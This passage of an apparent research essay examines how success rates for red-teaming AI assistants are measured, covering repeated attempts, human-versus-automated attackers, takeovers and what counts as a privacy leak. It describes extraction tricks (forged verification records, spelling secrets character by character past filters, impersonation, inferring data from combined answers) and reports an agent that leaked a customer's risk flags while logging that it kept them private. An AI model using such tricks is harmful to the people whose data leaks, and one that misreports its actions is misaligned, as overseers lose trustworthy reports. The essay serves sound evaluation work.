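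Success per message matters more when the number of messages is limited. A company testing its own assistant can send thousands of messages cheaply and mostly wants to know whether any of them works. The clinic's assistant cuts a caller off after 20 messages, so a test that allows 600 would overstate the risk from that caller.

The same arithmetic applies when many people attack one target. If each participant has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 independent participants succeeds is 95%. This helps explain how the crowd in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke every scenario when its best member did not. A fair comparison would match a crowd of several hundred people with several hundred runs of the program, ideally with different attacking models and starting points.

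### Repeated attempts in a US government test

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, shows the effect of repetition in practice. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with planted text meant to make it carry out one of five malicious tasks. Two of these tasks would disclose information. One was to send a two-factor login code to a stranger, and the other was to email out the five largest files in the user's cloud storage, then delete them and demand a ransom.

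The average success rate was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once. The rate rose to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

This is a large increase, but the formula above predicts a much larger one. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, almost every one would succeed at least once in 25 attempts. The actual increase was probably smaller because the attacks differed greatly in difficulty. For example, if a fifth of them never worked and the rest worked 71% of the time, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25.

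When targets differ in difficulty, repetition generally helps less than the average success rate would suggest. Both the formula's result and the 91% for 472 messages are therefore upper limits. A weak attacker would have failed some of the Crucible challenges no matter how many messages it sent.

CAISI also found that the average hid differences that matter for leaks. The success rate for stealing files was low, but one success would do far more damage than an unwanted email. Repeated attempts are realistic when an attacker can easily send another message, as with most email, but less so when a failed attempt alerts somebody.

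Developing a better attack can raise the success rate more than repeating an existing one. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. This is evidence for adapting attacks to the target, but it does not show which mode works better, because CAISI does not say how much of the work people did by hand.

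### Seven experts and two programs

A more recent experiment put people and programs to work on overlapping tasks. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, wanted to know whether agents resist planted instructions better when they receive untrusted text as an image. They needed strong attacks to find out, so they combined three sources:

- A small model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote short endings for fixed attack texts. It had 200 trials for each combination of target, task and goal.
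- An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote complete attack texts, 225 for each target when it read text and another 225 when it read images.
- Seven professional red-teamers spent 144 hours on the work, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one target.

The experts worked on simulated banking tasks, with goals that ranged from moving money to revealing one of the user's subscriptions. They could read the agent's replies and see its tool calls. The table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attack worked on the ordinary text version of the agent:

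| Target | Experts' attacks | Attacks from all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The two columns are probably comparable, although Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing them because, they say, the experts attacked 42 tasks and the combined figures cover 45. Each combined percentage for these four models matches a whole number of successes out of 42, and none matches a whole number out of 45. If the columns are comparable, the programs broke 15 tasks on GPT-5.4 mini that the experts did not.

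The programs added nothing on the two strongest models, but the team only tested those models by replaying attacks the programs had found against weaker targets. The experts attacked all four models directly, so the bottom two rows don't show that people are better than programs at attacking strong models.

The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 also depends on an instruction the team added to its system prompt, telling it to act without asking for clarification. None of the trials they report under the default prompt succeeded. A small change in the target can matter more than the choice of attacker.

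### What won a contest in extracting secrets

The tests by CAISI and by Zhang and colleagues include many goals other than leaks. A 2024 contest for SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, was entirely about extracting secrets. Teams first built defences around GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, then attacked one another's (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

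Each target had a six-character secret in its system prompt. A defence could add more instructions, a short program that filtered replies, and a second filter that used a language model. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that the models could still answer ordinary questions. Attackers could type messages on a web page or send them from a program through an API.

They produced 137,063 conversations, from which one can calculate four quite different success rates:

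| What counts as one attack | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 5,461 of 137,063 | 4% |
| One team's work on one defence | 610 of 1,186 | 51% |
| One team's work on all the defences it tried | 35 of 65 | 54% |
| All the teams' work on one defence | 44 of 44 | 100% |

The right rate to use depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to put a password in a system prompt should probably use the last one, since a single leak exposes the password. Someone estimating the threat from one determined team would use the second.

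Longer conversations did better, up to a point. The success rates below follow from the organisers' counts:

| Messages from the attacker | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 9.0% |
| 4 to 7 | 11.3% |
| More than 7 | 5.5% |

This does not prove that extra messages caused the successes, because attackers had more reason to continue when a conversation was going well. The scoring also encouraged longer conversations. In the final stage, a team lost 50 points out of a possible 1,000 or so for each new conversation with a defence, but no points for extra messages within a conversation. Some of the labels are also wrong. For example, if a team extracted one character in each of six conversations, only the last would count as a success.

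The winning teams adapted their attacks to each defence. Several defences contained fake secrets, so attackers extracted those first and told the model to disregard them. When a filter blocked the exact secret, attackers had the model describe the characters one at a time or encode them in other words. Two of the three winning teams began some conversations with harmless questions to make the model more cooperative. Some teams also learned from the defence itself, because certain filters behaved differently when a reply contained the real secret.

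Before the scored stage, teams could practise as much as they liked on copies of the defences with random secrets, so the small number of scored conversations behind a winning attack leaves out a lot of preparation. Counting only the final attack's messages would likewise leave out the training of AI attackers, which *AutoPI* (2026) notes often takes tens of thousands of queries.

The contest's organisers encouraged teams to automate but did not report success rates for each mode. The conversations had only 6,402 different openings (the first 20 characters), so teams reused their material heavily, but they could have done this with scripts or by pasting text by hand. The contest is good evidence that attackers do well when they learn how a defence works and adapt to it, but it cannot show whether a person or a program does this better.

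### When two success rates are comparable

Most of the problems above come from failing to meet the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates: the quantities must be comparable, and the judging must be accurate. They define a threat model as a criterion for success, a distribution of goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. Calculating a success rate also requires a rule for combining attempts into a single result, and changing that rule changes the quantity being measured.

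The main example concerns two automated ways of making a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. Their reported success rates were 89% and 31%. But the first method collected 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second collected a single reply. A request with only a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies 98% of the time.

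Chouldechova and colleagues tested how well repetition works by itself. They sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an attack that uses many attempts show that it beats simple repetition.

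Some success rates can't be compared directly because they combine attempts differently. The agent that Serpa and colleagues steered extracted a secret from about 82% of the models in their catalogue, and manual users of Crucible solved 47.6% of their cases. The first figure counts a model if it leaked even once, after any number of messages, while the second describes individual users who could quit at any time. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show whether hybrid attacks are better than manual ones.

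Even with identical rules, a judge can create a difference that does not exist. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

*T*α + *F*(1 − α),

where *T* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *F* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

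A judge can also make two equally successful modes look different. Suppose a person and a program each obtain the clinic patient's diagnosis in 40% of conversations. The program usually gets the exact wording of the record, and the person often gets a paraphrase. If the judge is a rule that recognises 95% of the program's leaks but only 60% of the person's, and never raises a false alarm, the measured rates will be 38% for the program and 24% for the person. Testers therefore need to check a sample of the judge's decisions in each mode, even when both modes use the same judge.

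A fair comparison of modes would give every attacker the same target, information and feedback. It would also randomly assign people and programs to tasks, and randomly choose which conversations a person takes over. The hardest part is setting equal budgets, because a hundred messages may take a person all day and a program less than a minute. Equal numbers of messages therefore favour the person, while equal hours favour the program. It would be better to publish success rates at several levels of messages, working hours and money, including the cost of training and preparation, because the better mode may depend on which of these is scarce.

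None of the main comparisons meets this standard. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people shows the largest gap in favour of automation, but Wallace and colleagues themselves say that it does not make GPT-Red universally better than human red-teamers. The table sets out the conditions behind each result:

| Comparison | Target | Access | Budget | Pooling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | 30 challenges, mostly on models from 2024 or earlier | Chat page or program, as each user preferred | Users decided when to stop | One user on one challenge | Automated 76.9%, hybrid 63.1%, manual 47.6% |
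| Li and colleagues | A small Llama 3 model with three defences, harmful requests | People held conversations; programs sent one message | Up to 30 minutes per human tester; program budgets varied | Up to three people against six programs | People 51.7% to 87.9%, programs 8.3% to 68.3% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 29 agent scenarios, most with a defence | Both received feedback from the agent | Hundreds of people; one search of up to 800 queries | Any person against a single search | People 100%, best individual 75%, search 69% |
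| Zhang and colleagues | Four agents on banking tasks | Both saw replies; programs searched against only two of the four | 144 expert hours; 200 trials or 225 texts per search | Any attack that worked | Programs raised the rate on one target from 47.6% to 83.3% and added nothing on three |
| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-5.1 in indirect prompt injection scenarios | GPT-Red could query the target; the human attacks came from an earlier contest | A very large training run; a three-week contest | Average over scenarios | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% |

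## How a takeover changes the unit of attack and the credit for a leak

When an attacker works alone, testers can pick any sensible rule for what counts as one attack and keep to it. A takeover makes the choice harder because two attackers share the conversation, and the second attacker's messages depend on what the first wrote and how the target replied.

### Messages, branches, conversations and campaigns

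Suppose the AI attacker in the clinic test sends ten messages in each of 19 conversations and gets nothing. In the 20th, the assistant mentions the diabetes nurse in its fourth reply, and a person takes over. The person makes three copies of the conversation and asks a different question in each. One of the answers confirms the diagnosis. Testers could report this in at least four ways:

| What counts as one attack | Attacks | Leaks | Success rate |
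|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 197 | 1 | 0.5% |
| One branch, followed to its end | 22 | 1 | 4.5% |
| One conversation, with all its copies | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The whole campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because most published rates give the share of goals that attackers met, not the share of attacks that worked. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* reports that 1.97% of messages on the Crucible website succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

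With a takeover, who gets credit for a leak also depends on the unit of attack. Counted by message, the person looks far better, with one leak from three messages compared with the AI's none from 194. But the person asked those three questions because of a clue the AI had obtained. Counted by conversation, the person and the AI share the one success, and the AI wrote four of its five messages. Counted by campaign, there is only one result, so the attackers can't be compared.

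Branching makes double counting easy. Each of the three copies contains the AI's four messages, so adding up the messages in every transcript gives 15, although the attackers sent only seven. Microsoft's CoPyRIT can keep a branch inside the original attack or make it a new one, so for identical work one tester could log one attack and another could log four.

Branches that share an opening are also not independent, since a lucky opening helps all of them. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found similar clustering when it replayed 4,371 attacks on 14 models. The attacks came from a public contest in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into paying the wrong recipient. At the levels where the bank's policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, 140 of 76,842 replays on unprotected agents ended in a forbidden payment. All 140 came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and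 one session produced 67 of them. Uchibeke therefore calculates the uncertainty by session, and testers who branch should likewise group their results by shared opening.

### A benchmark in which only the attacker remembers

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark accepted at this year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured how much depends on the number of attempts that count as one attack. An AI attacker has up to 15 rounds to make another AI break a rule in one of 21 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, themselves included, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 "battles". The table gives the share of battles that the attacker had won by a given round:

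| Rounds counted | Target: Opus 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the full paper. In their conference abstract, Jain and colleagues report 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds and the same 0 to 1% for the first round. Most of the scenarios are not about leaks. Attackers won 18 of 315 battles (5.7%) in the seven scenarios that the benchmark classes as data leaks or prompt extraction. Eleven of those wins came from one scenario, in which a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context.

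First messages can be stronger than this. In the small experiment in *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four successful jailbreaks came in the first round, so a person would have had nothing to take over in those cases.

A battle in this benchmark consists of up to 15 rounds, each a separate one-message conversation. The target starts each round in a fresh session, and only the attacker remembers the earlier ones. By contrast, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies multi-turn attacks, in which context builds up within one conversation. A person who took over a battle halfway would inherit the attacker's knowledge but no shared history with the target.

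That knowledge helps attackers a lot. Jain and colleagues gave some attackers 15 attempts without letting them see their earlier attempts or the replies. These attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers with the full history, including feedback from the scoring program, won 13. In the password scenario, attackers with the history won 6 of 12 battles and those without it won none of 12. So if a person reads an AI's failed attempts and then gets a leak in a new conversation, the AI may still deserve part of the credit.

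Letting the target remember earlier rounds too had the opposite effect, lowering the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5% of 54 battles. Nearly all of the drop came from the meeting-notes scenario, where wins fell from 13 of 18 to one, compared with a fall from 13 to 11 in the password scenario. The attackers also hadn't been told that the target would remember. This is thin evidence about leaks, but it is a good reason not to assume that a long AI-written opening helps the person who takes over from the AI.

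The benchmark also shows how the unit affects credit when several attackers work on the same targets. Jain and colleagues counted distinct successful texts, of which Opus alone found 53 and all three attackers together found 108. This is nearly the same as counting wins, because two attackers will almost never write the same long text, and the team had three times as many battles as Opus. The difference is much smaller when counting the pairings of scenario and target that were broken at least once. Opus alone broke 24, and the team broke 28.

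### What 14, 8 and 6 leaks measure

Suppose an AI leads 100 conversations with the clinic's assistant while a person watches. The person takes over 20 of them, and 8 of those leak. The AI finishes the other 80 alone, and 6 of those leak.

- The team's rate is 14 of 100, or 14%. It estimates how often the same AI and the same person would get a leak per conversation if the person went on choosing takeovers in the same way.
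- The rate after a takeover is 8 of 20, or 40%. It helps a manager to plan the person's time, because it gives the return on each takeover.
- The rate without a takeover is 6 of 80, or 7.5%. It describes the AI only in conversations that the person decided to leave alone.

None of these is the AI's own success rate. Nobody knows how many of the 20 conversations the AI would have turned into leaks if the person had not taken over. The AI's own rate could be anywhere from 6%, if it would have succeeded in none of them, to 26%, if it would have succeeded in all of them. The person's own rate is even less certain, since the person never started a conversation.

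The 32.5-point difference between 40% and 7.5% doesn't reliably measure what the person added, because it also depends on which conversations they took over. A sensible person takes over conversations that already look promising. Suppose the AI would have got 6 leaks from the same 20 conversations. The person then added two leaks, which is 10 percentage points in those conversations and 2 across all 100, and the subtraction would make their contribution look more than three times as large. If the person instead took over conversations in which the AI was stuck, they might deserve credit for all 8 leaks, and the subtraction would understate their contribution. The counts are the same in both cases, so we can't work out from them which is true.

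It seems better to credit the leak to the team, because giving all the credit to whoever wrote the last message, or half to each attacker, does not solve the problem. It also seems better to publish all three rates with the rule for takeovers, and to claim a separate contribution for the person only after testing it in an experiment.

### An experiment with three arms

Such an experiment could run as follows:

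1. The team fixes the handover point in advance, for example after the target's fourth reply, and the AI runs every conversation up to that point. Conversations that leak earlier count for the AI and go no further.
2. A program assigns each remaining conversation at random to one of three arms. In the first, the same AI continues. In the second, a person continues. In the third, the team sets the conversation aside, and the same person starts a new one with the same target without having read the opening.
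3. Every arm gets the same number of further messages, and a judge who doesn't know the arm decides whether each conversation leaked.

Copying each conversation into all three arms would save work, but a person who has read its opening can no longer start afresh on the same case. The person should switch between the two human arms in random order, so that practice does not favour either.

Suppose each arm has 40 conversations:

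| After the handover point | Leaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The AI continues | 5 of 40 | 12.5% |
| The person continues | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The person starts afresh | 10 of 40 | 25% |

The takeover adds 27.5 points over leaving the AI to finish, and the AI's opening adds 15 points over having the person start afresh. These gains add up to 42.5 points, more than the mixed attack's 40%. They can't be read as shares of that 40% because each compares the mixed attack with a different alternative.

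With so few conversations, some of this could be luck. For two independent groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the usual standard error of the difference is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ].

The standard error for the takeover against the AI is 9.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 9 to 46 points, and the takeover very probably helped. For the AI's opening, the standard error is 10.3 points and the interval runs from about −5 to 35 points, so the opening may have helped a great deal, made no difference or done slight harm.

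The real uncertainty is probably a little larger. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to test intervals based on the same approximation for single success rates. Even with 100 data points, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which performed much better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that most versions of bootstrapping, which resamples the data to get an interval, fail even at around 50 data points, whereas classical significance tests stay reliable, if cautious. One such test, Fisher's exact test, gives a 23% probability of a difference of at least 15 points if the opening has no effect, and a 1% probability of a difference of at least 27.5 points.

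The team would need about 150 conversations in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 25% and 40%. The two human arms together would require about 300 conversations by hand, which may help explain the lack of published tests.

### Handovers between AI models

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which one AI model takes over from another. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start on 500 real software bugs and a stronger one take over partway. They fixed seven handover points in advance and compared only tasks that had reached the handover. They also set the points separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, because easy tasks finish early and a late handover would otherwise leave mostly hard ones. Testers looking for leaks face the same problem, because conversations still going at message ten are mostly difficult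 ones. A person who always takes over late will therefore look worse than one who takes over early.

The results fit the three arms closely, with one addition:

| Who worked on the bug | Claude models, solved | GPT models, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model throughout | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model continues, with the full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model continues, with the edited files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
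| Stronger model starts afresh | 79.2% | 83.7% |

The takeover added 8.5 and 8.8 points over leaving the weaker model to finish, but the stronger model would have done 10 and 16.2 points better without the weaker model's opening. For the Claude models, starting again was also cheaper, at $0.90 a task against $1.61, even including the cost of the abandoned work. Comparing only the first two rows would have made the handover look like a success.

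An inherited opening can sometimes help. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the handover with questions that require a long web search, the stronger GPT model closed 95.8% of the gap between the two models and needed about three fewer steps than when starting from scratch. Facts already found seem to carry over better than half-finished reasoning, and the clue about the diabetes nurse is such a fact.

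The handover point matters too. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), a Qwen model took over interrupted coding tasks from another run of the same model, with or without that run's full record. When the takeover came after the first edit, the record barely helped (50.7% of tasks solved with it, 49.3% without). When it came after the first edit that followed a failed test, the record raised the solve rate from 35.5% to 48.4%, but on only 31 runs, a gain of four tasks. A three-arm experiment with a single handover point is therefore weak evidence about takeovers at other points.

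Results may not carry over to another pair of attackers either. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), nine models each wrote the last reply in conversations opened by each of the nine. On a test of following instructions, another model's opening changed the finishing model's success rate by −8 to +13 points, compared with conversations it had opened itself. About a quarter of the 72 mixed pairings showed a statistically significant change. The paper gives each model one score for how much its openings affect other models and another for how much other models' openings affect it. Together these scores explained 70% to 74% of the variation, and the rest depended on the particular pair. The design also covers a case missing from the three arms, in which the second attacker opens and the first one finishes. Adding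 an arm where a person opens and the AI finishes would show whether the person is better at openings, at endings or at both.

All of this evidence is indirect, because in these experiments the opening affected only the model that took over. In an attack, the target also reads the opening, which may make it more or less likely to comply.

### Replaying a leak

Once a mixed attack has succeeded, a way to judge the opening that takes less work is to run the attack again without it. But even a successful attack may fail when repeated unchanged. Jain and colleagues replayed the fixed texts of 62 successful attacks from their benchmark, three times each, against the model that each had beaten. The replays succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%), compared with 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two models. A single failed replay is therefore no evidence that the original leak didn't happen. The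 team needs to replay the attack many times both with and without the opening and compare the success rates.

Uchibeke did this on a large scale with the contest attacks, sending either the attacker's whole sequence of messages or only the last one. In one family of attacks, 112 of 2,183 replays succeeded with the earlier messages and 1 of 2,184 without them. Almost all of those successes came from attacks in which the person had forged the record of a security check, so that the agent treated the recipient as already verified. Attacks that claimed authority succeeded 13 times in 17,666 with the earlier messages and 5 times in 18,885 without them. The remaining families hardly ever worked either way. The forged records came from only eight sessions and the attackers' goal was money, so these figures are weak evidence about leaks, but they show that an average over all attacks can hide how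 essential the earlier messages are to one technique.

If the person's last message gets the diagnosis about as often by itself as it does after the AI's four messages, the opening probably wasn't needed to make the target leak, but it may still have shown the person what to ask. A question about the diabetes nurse might work in a new conversation, but the person knows to ask it only because the nurse came up in the AI's conversation. Replay measures only the opening's effect on the target. Comparing with the fresh-start arm of the experiment, where the person has not read the opening, also measures the effect of what the person learned from it.

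An attack can also fail in a full replay for a reason unrelated to its strength. If the target's second reply differs from the original, the third message may no longer make sense. To test the last message fairly, the team should also restore the original replies up to the handover point and let the target answer only from there.

### What the log must record

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that testers often cannot repair a flawed success rate afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. The Crucible researchers, for example, could only infer who or what had written each message. For a test with takeovers, the log should contain at least the following:

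- The author of every message, as Khraishi and colleagues advise for any system that switches models. For an AI this includes the exact version and its instructions, and for a person a code that stays the same across conversations.
- Both versions of any message that one attacker drafted and another edited, and the exact text that the target received.
- The target's unedited replies and tool calls, with its version and settings.
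- The message at which each takeover happened, the reason for it, and what the person had read by then. The log should also list conversations that the person looked at and left alone, because they show how selective the person was.
- The parent of every branch, the message at which it split off, and whether the team restored any databases the target had changed.
- Every discarded attempt, including conversations that crashed, branches that went nowhere and practice runs against the same target.
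- The first reply that disclosed protected information, since the AI may have obtained the leak before the person took over.

Jain and colleagues saved every attacking text and every reply from their main battles, but they did not save the target's replies in the replays, which limits how far anyone can rescore the replays under a different rule.

Discarded attempts are the easiest to lose, because a tester looking for leaks has little reason to keep them. If a person tries ten branches from the reply about the nurse and saves only the one that worked, the log will contain one attempt and one leak.

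## Which human moves count as attacks

A log can record who wrote every message without showing which messages were attacks. In the clinic test, the AI attacker pretends to be a colleague, which almost anyone would call an attack. It then asks to move an appointment, and the person who takes over asks what the visit is for. Honest callers ask such questions every day, but these two messages elicit the diagnosis.

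Testers could define an attack in at least three ways:

- **By intent:** the sender is trying to get information that they have no right to.
- **By form:** the message uses a recognisable trick, such as impersonation, a forged record or an order to ignore earlier instructions.
- **By outcome:** the reply discloses information in breach of the rules for that information.

Defining an attack by its outcome only works if somebody can say what the rules are. Researchers who study privacy in AI agents mostly define those rules using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which is the de facto standard according to *PrivacyFlow* (2026).

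### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that surveillance in public places can violate privacy even when any passer-by could have seen the same things, because each setting has its own norms about which information people may gather there and where it may go next. For example, Zimmer (2005) writes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that in a medical setting it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition, but not of their salary.

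Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, builds the theory from four claims:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. It does not require secrecy, and a leak is not a harm just because information has moved.
2. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social context, such as health care, education or friendship.
3. A complete norm specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what condition it passes. She calls the condition the transmission principle. Examples are consent, confidentiality and a court's warrant.
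4. People can criticise the norms themselves, by asking whose interests they serve, whether they respect ethical and political values, and whether they help the context to achieve its purpose.

When a patient's doctor reads her diagnosis in the clinic's records, the sender is the clinic, the recipient is the doctor, and the condition is medical confidentiality. When the assistant mentions the diabetes nurse to a caller, the patient, the sender and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is a stranger and the only condition for sharing the information is that the stranger asked.

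A tester who leaves out one of the five will get inconsistent judgments. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys in which people interpreted incomplete descriptions of a data practice differently. "Do not reveal the diagnosis" is incomplete, so two judges could reasonably disagree about whether the assistant may tell the patient herself.

The fourth claim supports confidentiality but also allows exceptions to it. Patients who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. But protecting health can also justify telling public health officials about an infection against the patient's wishes.

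Testers still need a source for the norms. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes researchers who took them from legislation and others who surveyed the public. Another source is a company's own policy, which can differ from custom. The clinic's policy allows its assistant to give callers only opening hours and free slots. Telling the patient her own diagnosis would break that policy, but few people would say that it violated her privacy. Testers should state which rules they use and report separately any rule that looks wrong.

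Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information. The random codes that Serpa and colleagues hid in system prompts are not about anyone, so the only norm for them is the owner's policy. The theory is also a way to judge flows of information rather than messages, and an innocent question can lead to a bad flow.

### Four moves at the clinic

The three definitions give different answers in four simple cases:

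| What happens | Attack by intent? | Attack by form? | Attack by outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour giving the patient a lift asks which entrance to use, and the assistant names the diabetes clinic | No | No | Yes |
| A stranger claims to be the patient, and the assistant refuses to help | Yes | Yes | No |
| A caller works out the diagnosis from two lists of free slots | Yes | No | Depends on whether the rules cover what the answers reveal together |
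| A caller guesses that the PIN is the patient's birthday, and the assistant confirms it | Yes | Not from one guess | Yes |

The neighbour's question exposes a leak that the clinic should fix, but it would be odd to call it an attack. If a red-teamer sends the same words, the intent behind them makes them an attack.

The false claim shows why defining attacks by their outcome makes a success rate meaningless. The assistant refused, so no information flowed and, under that definition, no attack occurred. If testers excluded every failed attempt this way, every attacker would have a 100% success rate.

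The wording of a caller's claim to be the patient doesn't show whether it is an attack, because the real patient would say the same thing. If the assistant believes the claim without checking, it can only reach the right person by luck. Even a true claim may not be enough, since a US health privacy rule that Nissenbaum quotes allows patients to see psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval.

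Suppose a colleague knows that a patient is about to book an appointment for ten o'clock on Thursday. The colleague asks the assistant for Thursday's free slots before the patient books and again afterwards. The only ten o'clock slot missing from the second list is the diabetes nurse's, so the colleague can infer whom the patient is seeing. Both lists contain only free slots, which the assistant may give to anyone.

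Nissenbaum discusses this kind of inference at length, starting with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest tells guests at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first to confess to him. Neither of them names the murderer, but anyone who heard both remarks can infer that it is the guest.

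Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold certain facts does not extend to whatever can be inferred from them, though companies often assume it does. A heart condition is still subject to its own norms even if somebody can predict it from step counts. She adds that there may be a good case for tightening the rules on the underlying facts. The clinic could easily do this by listing free times without saying who is available.

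It seems right to count the two lists as an extraction failure if the answers identify the diagnosis when combined with facts the threat model allows the caller to have. A judge that checks one reply at a time will miss this failure. How to score answers that only narrow down the diagnosis is a separate question.

How to judge the PIN case depends on how much the caller already knew. A blind guess at six digits has one chance in a million. If the caller assumes the PIN is a date, there are about 36,500 possibilities in a century, or 365 if the caller also knows the year of birth. With the year known, three tries would succeed about 0.8% of the time if the assumption is right, compared with 0.0003% for blind guesses. A caller who knows the exact birthday may need only one try. The assistant is still at fault for confirming the PIN, but what the caller knew before the call did most to narrow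 down the possibilities.

In a test, it is best to count attempts by intent and leaks by outcome. The team decides in advance who will attack and counts every message or conversation from that attacker as an attempt, including greetings. This avoids guessing at motives, which no one can observe in an AI. Judging messages by their form is more useful for filtering a live service, where only the text is available, and for checking whether attackers followed the rules.

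Counting attacks by form would also distort any comparison between the AI and the person. The AI demanded the diagnosis, repeated the demand in another language and impersonated a colleague, which would count as three failed attacks. The booking request and the question about the visit would not count as attacks, so the log would include the leak but no attack that caused it.

### Leaks without an attacker

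The joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes (Baek et al.) is good evidence that agents mishandle data when nobody is attacking them. Each institute wrote six of the 12 routine tasks and ran all 12 on a system it had built independently. Three unnamed models each attempted every task ten times at each institute, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and judged the results against 5 to 15 narrow criteria per task. The agents worked in realistic settings that contained many files and records unrelated to the task.

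Pooling the two institutes' counts gives the following shares of runs:

| Agent | Did the whole task correctly | Broke no data-handling rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| Model B | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| Model C | 52% | 45% | 22% |

Across all three models, the agents broke at least one data-handling rule in 287 of the 678 runs that the judge could score for safety, or 42%. Some rules covered other mistakes, such as inviting the wrong person to a meeting, so not every breach was a disclosure. The agents met most of the individual criteria, and a typical failed run contained one or two mistakes.

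The agents were good at recognising obvious secrets such as passwords, but had more trouble when what they could share depended on the audience. In one task, the agent had to pass a customer's request to two outside partners without revealing the customer's identity to one or the contract terms to the other. In another, the agent copied settings from a private code repository to a public one. In the Korean institute's runs, Models A and B met every criterion for doing the job, but at most one run in ten followed all the safety rules.

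Some breaches were unrelated to anything the user wanted. In a few runs of an onboarding task, the agent emailed addresses it had made up instead of looking up the real ones. In another task, a customer asked for a refund for a faulty headset. The agent found that the company had flagged the customer as a critical risk, and noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal this. It then pasted its report for the supervisor, including the risk flags, into its reply to the customer, and recorded that it had kept the flags private.

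The customer had not asked about any flags and had used no trick, so this was not an attack in intent or form. The agent had also reasoned correctly about the rule it then broke. *PrivacyFlow* cites earlier findings of the same gap between understanding a privacy boundary and respecting it. For this reason, *AgentCIScope* (2026) tests whether agents cause improper information flows while they work, not only whether they can recognise them. *Got a Secret?* (2026) also reports that agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after other agents had done so.

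One of the 12 tasks is harder to classify. A customer with a delayed laptop keeps pressing the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to share. Baek and colleagues count this as ordinary use, and real customers do behave this way. But persistence is also a standard red-teaming technique, and it worked here. In all of the Singapore institute's runs of this task, Models A and C handled the delivery query perfectly but broke a safety rule. Leaving the task out changes the overall result very little, since agents still broke a rule in about 40% of the remaining runs.

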